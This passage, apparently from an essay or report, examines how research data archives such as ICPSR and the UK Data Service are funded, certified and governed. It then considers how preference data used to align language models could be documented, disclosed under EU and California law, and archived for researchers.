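ICPSR's members control its budget through the Council, but they supply only a small part of the money. ICPSR took in $27.4 million in its 2024 fiscal year, with 17% coming from membership fees and $20.0 million from sponsored projects. It has 824 members, so the average fee is about $6,000 a year. Sponsors pay for one topic over a fixed period, so funding for a single collection can run out while the rest of the archive still has money. ICPSR's *April 2024 Minutes* (2024) describe how its archive of addiction and HIV data got its funding renewed in the short time between Congress passing a budget and the old funding expiring.

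The UK Data Service has a single award of £37.5 million for six years, or about £6.25 million a year. Its *Annual Report* for the year to March 2025 counts almost 10,000 datasets, 910 of them new, and 54,427 registered users. The annual funding works out at about £6,900 per new dataset, but it also pays for a great deal of other work. A team of 13 in Manchester, for example, has £7 million of the award for training and user support, according to the University of Manchester's *£7m investment in UK Data Service for social science skills training* (2023). Curating a typical dataset therefore probably costs less than £6,900, though a difficult one could cost far more.

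Hugging Face raised $235 million from investors in 2023 and does not publish what it spends on hosting datasets. Its great advantage is speed. Argilla could publish corrected versions of the UltraFeedback pairs without asking anyone's permission, whereas an archive would have required an agreement and a review first. But when an uploader changes jobs, no one else has a duty to answer questions or act on a report of an error.

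### Funding trouble in 2025 and 2026

The US museum and library agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the National Science Foundation all cancelled grants to ICPSR in the first half of 2025. ICPSR's *Council Minutes June 18, 2025* (2025) nonetheless report a projected surplus of at least $1.6 million for that year. The Council approved a $15.5 million operating budget for the following year, out of a total of about $30 million including sponsored projects. ICPSR had $10 million in reserve, enough for about four months, and its director wanted to raise that to six months.

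Its members were also short of money. Sweden decided to end its national membership after the 2026 fiscal year because of budget cuts, and ICPSR was negotiating with several large institutions to keep them as members. The Council raised fees by 3%. One of the curation unit's goals is "single quality checks", which probably means fewer datasets will get a second reading. This would save a lot of time, but second readings also catch slips like those in PRISM's paper.

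Some of the pressure was political. The director told the Council that researchers were censoring themselves to protect their federal funding, and that measures of gender identity and sexuality were disappearing from data. ICPSR also took legal advice on new US rules that restrict sharing bulk data with users in six countries, including China and Russia. A US archive of preference data might have to turn away researchers in China under the same rules, however good their proposals were.

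ICPSR staff downloaded more than 1,500 government datasets at risk of deletion. Volunteers have added over 4,000 more to DataLumos, ICPSR's collection of government data, since February 2025, according to the Data Rescue Project's *Thank you Maggie Levenstein, outgoing ICPSR Director*.

The UK Data Service's award runs to 2030, but one of its hosts, the University of Essex, is in difficulty. The university's *Steps Towards a Sustainable Future* (2025) announced the loss of about 200 academic posts within the academic year and about 200 professional posts over two years. Essex houses the UK Data Archive, a partner in the service, which has some protection because the research council's grant is separate from student fees. The council is also reviewing how it provides data services, and its parent body, UKRI, reports spending £3 million on nine pilot projects to test alternatives.

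Commercial hosts can disappear faster. In July 2025 Meta closed Papers with Code, a website that many machine learning researchers used to find datasets and compare results. Copies of its data survived elsewhere, but the pages people had linked to for years were lost.

### What CoreTrustSeal certifies

CoreTrustSeal is a non-profit organisation that certifies data repositories. Applicants must provide evidence on 16 requirements, which cover the organisation, its handling of data, and its technology. Every requirement is mandatory and has equal weight, so good security cannot make up for a missing preservation plan. Staff from other repositories review the evidence. Before they start, they check that the applicant has a clearly defined group of users and practises active preservation, according to CoreTrustSeal's *Best Practice for Reviewers* (2026). Active preservation means maintaining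 files so that people can still open and understand them, rather than just storing them.

Certificates expire, and only 133 of the 263 repositories that had ever earned the seal had a valid certificate in November 2025, according to Slovenia's social science data archive (ADP, 2025). ICPSR last renewed its certificate in 2024.

CoreTrustSeal shows that a repository has sound procedures, not that its datasets are correct. Certification would not have revealed the swapped column in the European Values Study. A dataset cannot earn the seal, but its makers can check their own work against the same requirements. The table applies five of them to PRISM, which its team hosts on GitHub and Hugging Face, using the requirement names from the 2023–2025 version.

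| Requirement | How PRISM does |
|---|---|
| Rights Management | Good for text, with separate licences for participants' words and for model responses. The licences do not mention the ratings |
| Continuity of Service | Weak. Two hosts protect against one of them closing, but only the team can act on a request for deletion |
| Preservation Plan | Weak. The team promises no updates except deletions |
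| Quality Assurance | Good. The codebooks have full counts, which expose slips in the paper |
| Reuse | Very good. The codebooks explain the questions and the empty cells |

The weak preservation plan matters less than it would for a survey from the 1960s, because PRISM's files are plain text that almost any program can read. The lack of continuity in who looks after the data is more serious, because the team's members will move on to other work.

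CoreTrustSeal (2026) describes continuity as one of the hardest requirements for small repositories. It recommends a template by Jonas Recker and colleagues for planning a repository's closure. The template covers who would take over the data, what the new host would need and who would tell users. A dataset team could answer these questions in an afternoon, and finding a successor is much easier while the team still works together.

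### Retracted datasets and missing licences

The best evidence on what happens without such planning comes from other kinds of machine learning data. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of images of people. In 2019, after criticism over privacy, the creators of two of these datasets withdrew them: DukeMTMC, taken from cameras on a university campus, and MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft had compiled from photographs on the web. Researchers kept using both, often through derived datasets that other people still hosted.

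Taking down the original therefore did little to stop its use. When a page vanishes, people also can't tell whether the data was harmful, faulty or out of date. Archives can stop distributing a dataset without deleting it, whereas Hugging Face's delete button does both. ICPSR's *Repository Operations* explains that its deaccession policy allows ICPSR to keep the archived copy after distribution ends. ICPSR can then leave a public record that gives the reason. Such a record would not have recalled copies of DukeMTMC, but a reviewer who looked the dataset up would have known to object.

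Licences go missing as data moves from one site to another. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced the history of more than 1,800 text datasets in an audit released in 2023. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence, and more than half of the stated licences were wrong. The errors often made a dataset look freer to use than its creators intended. The group cut the share without a licence to about 30% by going back to the original papers and repositories. Most of the missing licences had therefore existed all along, and a curator could have copied them over with little effort.

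In 2024 the group extended its audit to nearly 4,000 datasets of text, speech and video. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences themselves, but over 80% of the material they drew on carried non-commercial restrictions, a problem that copying cannot fix. The same problem arises in preference data when a team puts an open licence on model responses even though the model's developer restricts their use.

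### What developers disclose about their raters

Most preference data never reaches a host, because the companies that collect it keep it. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documentation for six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Only Anthropic had published preference data from its work on these models, in the Helpful and Harmless dataset.

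He also asked what each company had disclosed about hiring and preparing raters.

| Document | What it discloses about raters |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 contractors, 53% in Southeast Asia and 17% in the US. 75% were under 35. The instructions are public |
| Anthropic, Helpful and Harmless (2022) | All in the US, 68% white, over 70% with a degree. Screenshots and excerpts of the instructions |
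| Meta, Llama 2 (2023) | Tests of reading, writing and judgement, possibly only for people who wrote example answers. No headcount or demographics |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2023) and later | Nothing new |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 (2024) | Several outside companies supply the workers |
| Google, Gemma, and Alibaba, Qwen | Nothing |

Xu and colleagues summarise these findings by writing that major developers "virtually stopped" reporting on raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. That is accurate for backgrounds, but reporting on training declined a little more slowly, because Llama 2's report still described some screening in 2023.

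Chalkidis does not rule out commercial secrecy, but he suggests three other reasons for the silence: companies now write mainly about new abilities such as reasoning and using tools, they may have nothing new to report about collecting feedback, and AI models now produce much of the data that people used to. The last reason only partly excuses the silence, because labels from a model need documentation too, and journalists still report on data work that companies outsource to poorer countries. His survey is one person's reading of public documents up to August 2025, so it cannot show what the companies record internally.

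The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores large developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score was 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The average fell partly because the researchers made the questions tougher and added companies. IBM scored 95, so a commercial developer can answer nearly all of the questions.

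Disclosure has improved in at least one case. The chipmaker NVIDIA first published HelpSteer2 with only the average of several raters' scores for each response. It later added the individual ratings, so researchers can see where raters disagreed.

### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. The official template covers every stage of training, including alignment, so it includes preference data. But companies only have to describe their sources broadly, and they don't have to report facts about raters. They also have to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type that they used. Anthropic's 169,000 pairs would fall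 far below that threshold, because modern models train on trillions of words.

The Act also requires fuller technical documentation, including how the developer obtained and selected its data. Regulators can request this documentation, but the public cannot.

California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, and its definition of training includes fine-tuning, so it covers preference data. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, the rough number of data points, any personal information, any cleaning, the dates of collection and, for labelled data, the types of labels. This is closer to a codebook than anything in the EU template. Still, a company could probably comply by writing that contractors chose the better of two responses. The law does not require it to explain what "better"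 meant, who the contractors were or how often they disagreed.

Under both laws, the public could therefore learn that preference data exists, but neither law would let anyone reuse or check it. A regulator who wanted more could require the codebook without the data. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published much of what such a codebook would contain, apparently without harm to their business.

### Data consortia and open feedback

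Jo and Gebru proposed that institutions share the cost of data through consortia, as libraries do. Libraries began to form consortia in the early twentieth century, and an international association counted more than 170 by 2003. Members buy expensive subscriptions together, avoid collecting the same material twice and take on projects that none could afford alone. Small members gain the most, since few people would otherwise discover their collections.

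Lambert puts a small contract for human preference data at around $500,000. If a consortium for preference data charged ICPSR's average fee of about $6,000, it would need more than 80 members to pay for one such contract, with nothing left for curation. Universities alone are unlikely to match a large developer's spending, but they could more easily afford to look after data that others have already paid for.

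Jo and Gebru also report that critics in the 1990s and 2000s accused library consortia of bureaucracy, delay and needless committees. Members that paid more could also gain more power. This imbalance would be extreme in AI, because one large company could outspend all the universities combined, and it might still keep its best data to itself. ICPSR's Council, whose members serve four-year terms with the approval of the whole membership, is one way to limit a large payer's influence, though sponsors still choose which topics to fund.

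*The Future of Open Human Feedback* (Don-Yehiya and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public pool of feedback that people give while using chatbots for their own purposes. Communities would run specialised models, such as models for a particular language or profession, and improve them with their members' corrections. Better models would attract more users, who would give more feedback, and some of it would go into the public pool. The proposal draws on Wikipedia, open-source software and citizen science, where volunteers have kept large projects going for decades. The browser extension ShareLM has the same lead author.

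A pool of feedback from volunteers would be fresher and more varied than data from a one-off contract. But volunteers are not a representative sample of any population, and people who correct a chatbot without pay may have unusual tastes. Chalkidis finds the idea promising and asks who would govern the pool and how to keep companies from taking control of it. Maintenance is another problem, because volunteers tend to prefer adding data to checking it. An archive could take regular snapshots of the pool, document them and handle withdrawals. A public funder might pay for part of this. In the UK, a £22 million programme of new data services includes a national service through which people can donate data from their apps and devices, according to UKAuthority's *Smart Data Research announces £22 million investment*.

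### An archive for confidential company data

Neither proposal would open the data that companies already hold, but a company could deposit its data with an archive that admits only approved researchers. ICPSR already runs one for social media data, the Social Media Archive (SOMAR), which holds data from a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. SOMAR vets each research team, and approved researchers can use the data only inside its secure environment. In 2025, ICPSR was also completing an agreement to manage property tax data from Zillow, which lists homes for sale.

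For preference data, a company would deposit the judgements, a code for each rater, the instructions raters were given at the time and the name of the model that wrote each response. The archive would publish a codebook. Researchers would work on the archive's servers and take out only tables that staff had checked. They could then study whether raters in one country are stricter than those in another, or whether a change in the instructions changed the labels. They could also test the company's public statements about its raters.

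Checking results is manageable work. The UK Data Service's secure environment approved 145 sets of results in six months, and those without problems took two days on average. ICPSR carried out 439 disclosure reviews between July 2024 and March 2025. Checking free text would take longer, because an example conversation in an article is harder to clear than a table of averages.

An earlier partnership, Social Science One, shows the main weakness of the arrangement. Through it, Facebook gave approved researchers data on the links that people shared. In 2021 an Italian researcher noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had published. The company had left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it had not worked out. By then, researchers had spent months on the faulty data. An archive can check whether a file is consistent, but not whether the company left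 something out. The deposit agreement should therefore give the archive the right to compare a sample with the company's own records, such as the number of judgements the company paid for.

### Would companies take part?

Preference data can still be worth archiving even though it loses value for training as models change. Meta used Anthropic's dataset and OpenAI's older comparisons to start its reward models for Llama 2 while it was still collecting its own. Age matters even less for research on people. A record of what raters found offensive in 2022 becomes more useful once there is a similar record from 2032 to compare it with, and no one can collect the 2022 answers later.

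Curation is also slow by the standards of developers, who work in weeks, but archives can move faster when they have to. The UK Data Service prepared important survey data on the pandemic within two months of the first British lockdown. It has also built a tool that uses language models to help curators find sensitive variables. Much of the delay comes from reconstructing what the original team knew, so a team that writes its codebook during collection saves the archive most of that work. Not every dataset needs full curation, so an archive could check most deposits briefly and closely review only the few that many people reuse.

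Companies have a serious reason not to share recent preference data, since it shows competitors what they reward and what they paid raters to produce. But this objection conflicts with the claim that preference data soon becomes outdated, because releasing data that is worthless after two years would give competitors very little. Any data that is still valuable by then is worth preserving. An embargo of two or three years would suit most companies, provided that they deposit the data at once, while the people who understand it are still there. Archives could also have users sign a contract that forbids training commercial models on the data.

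The objection that companies gain little by sharing is harder to answer. Outsiders find errors for free, as Argilla did in UltraFeedback, but a company may not want them found. NVIDIA probably shares data partly because it sells the chips on which other people train models. For most developers, the benefits are too small and uncertain to justify the legal work. Social media companies faced the same choice, and the EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to give vetted researchers access to data. SOMAR helps platforms comply. A similar requirement for preference data would probably achieve more than further appeals to openness. Public funders could act sooner by requiring grant recipients to deposit their data in an archive.
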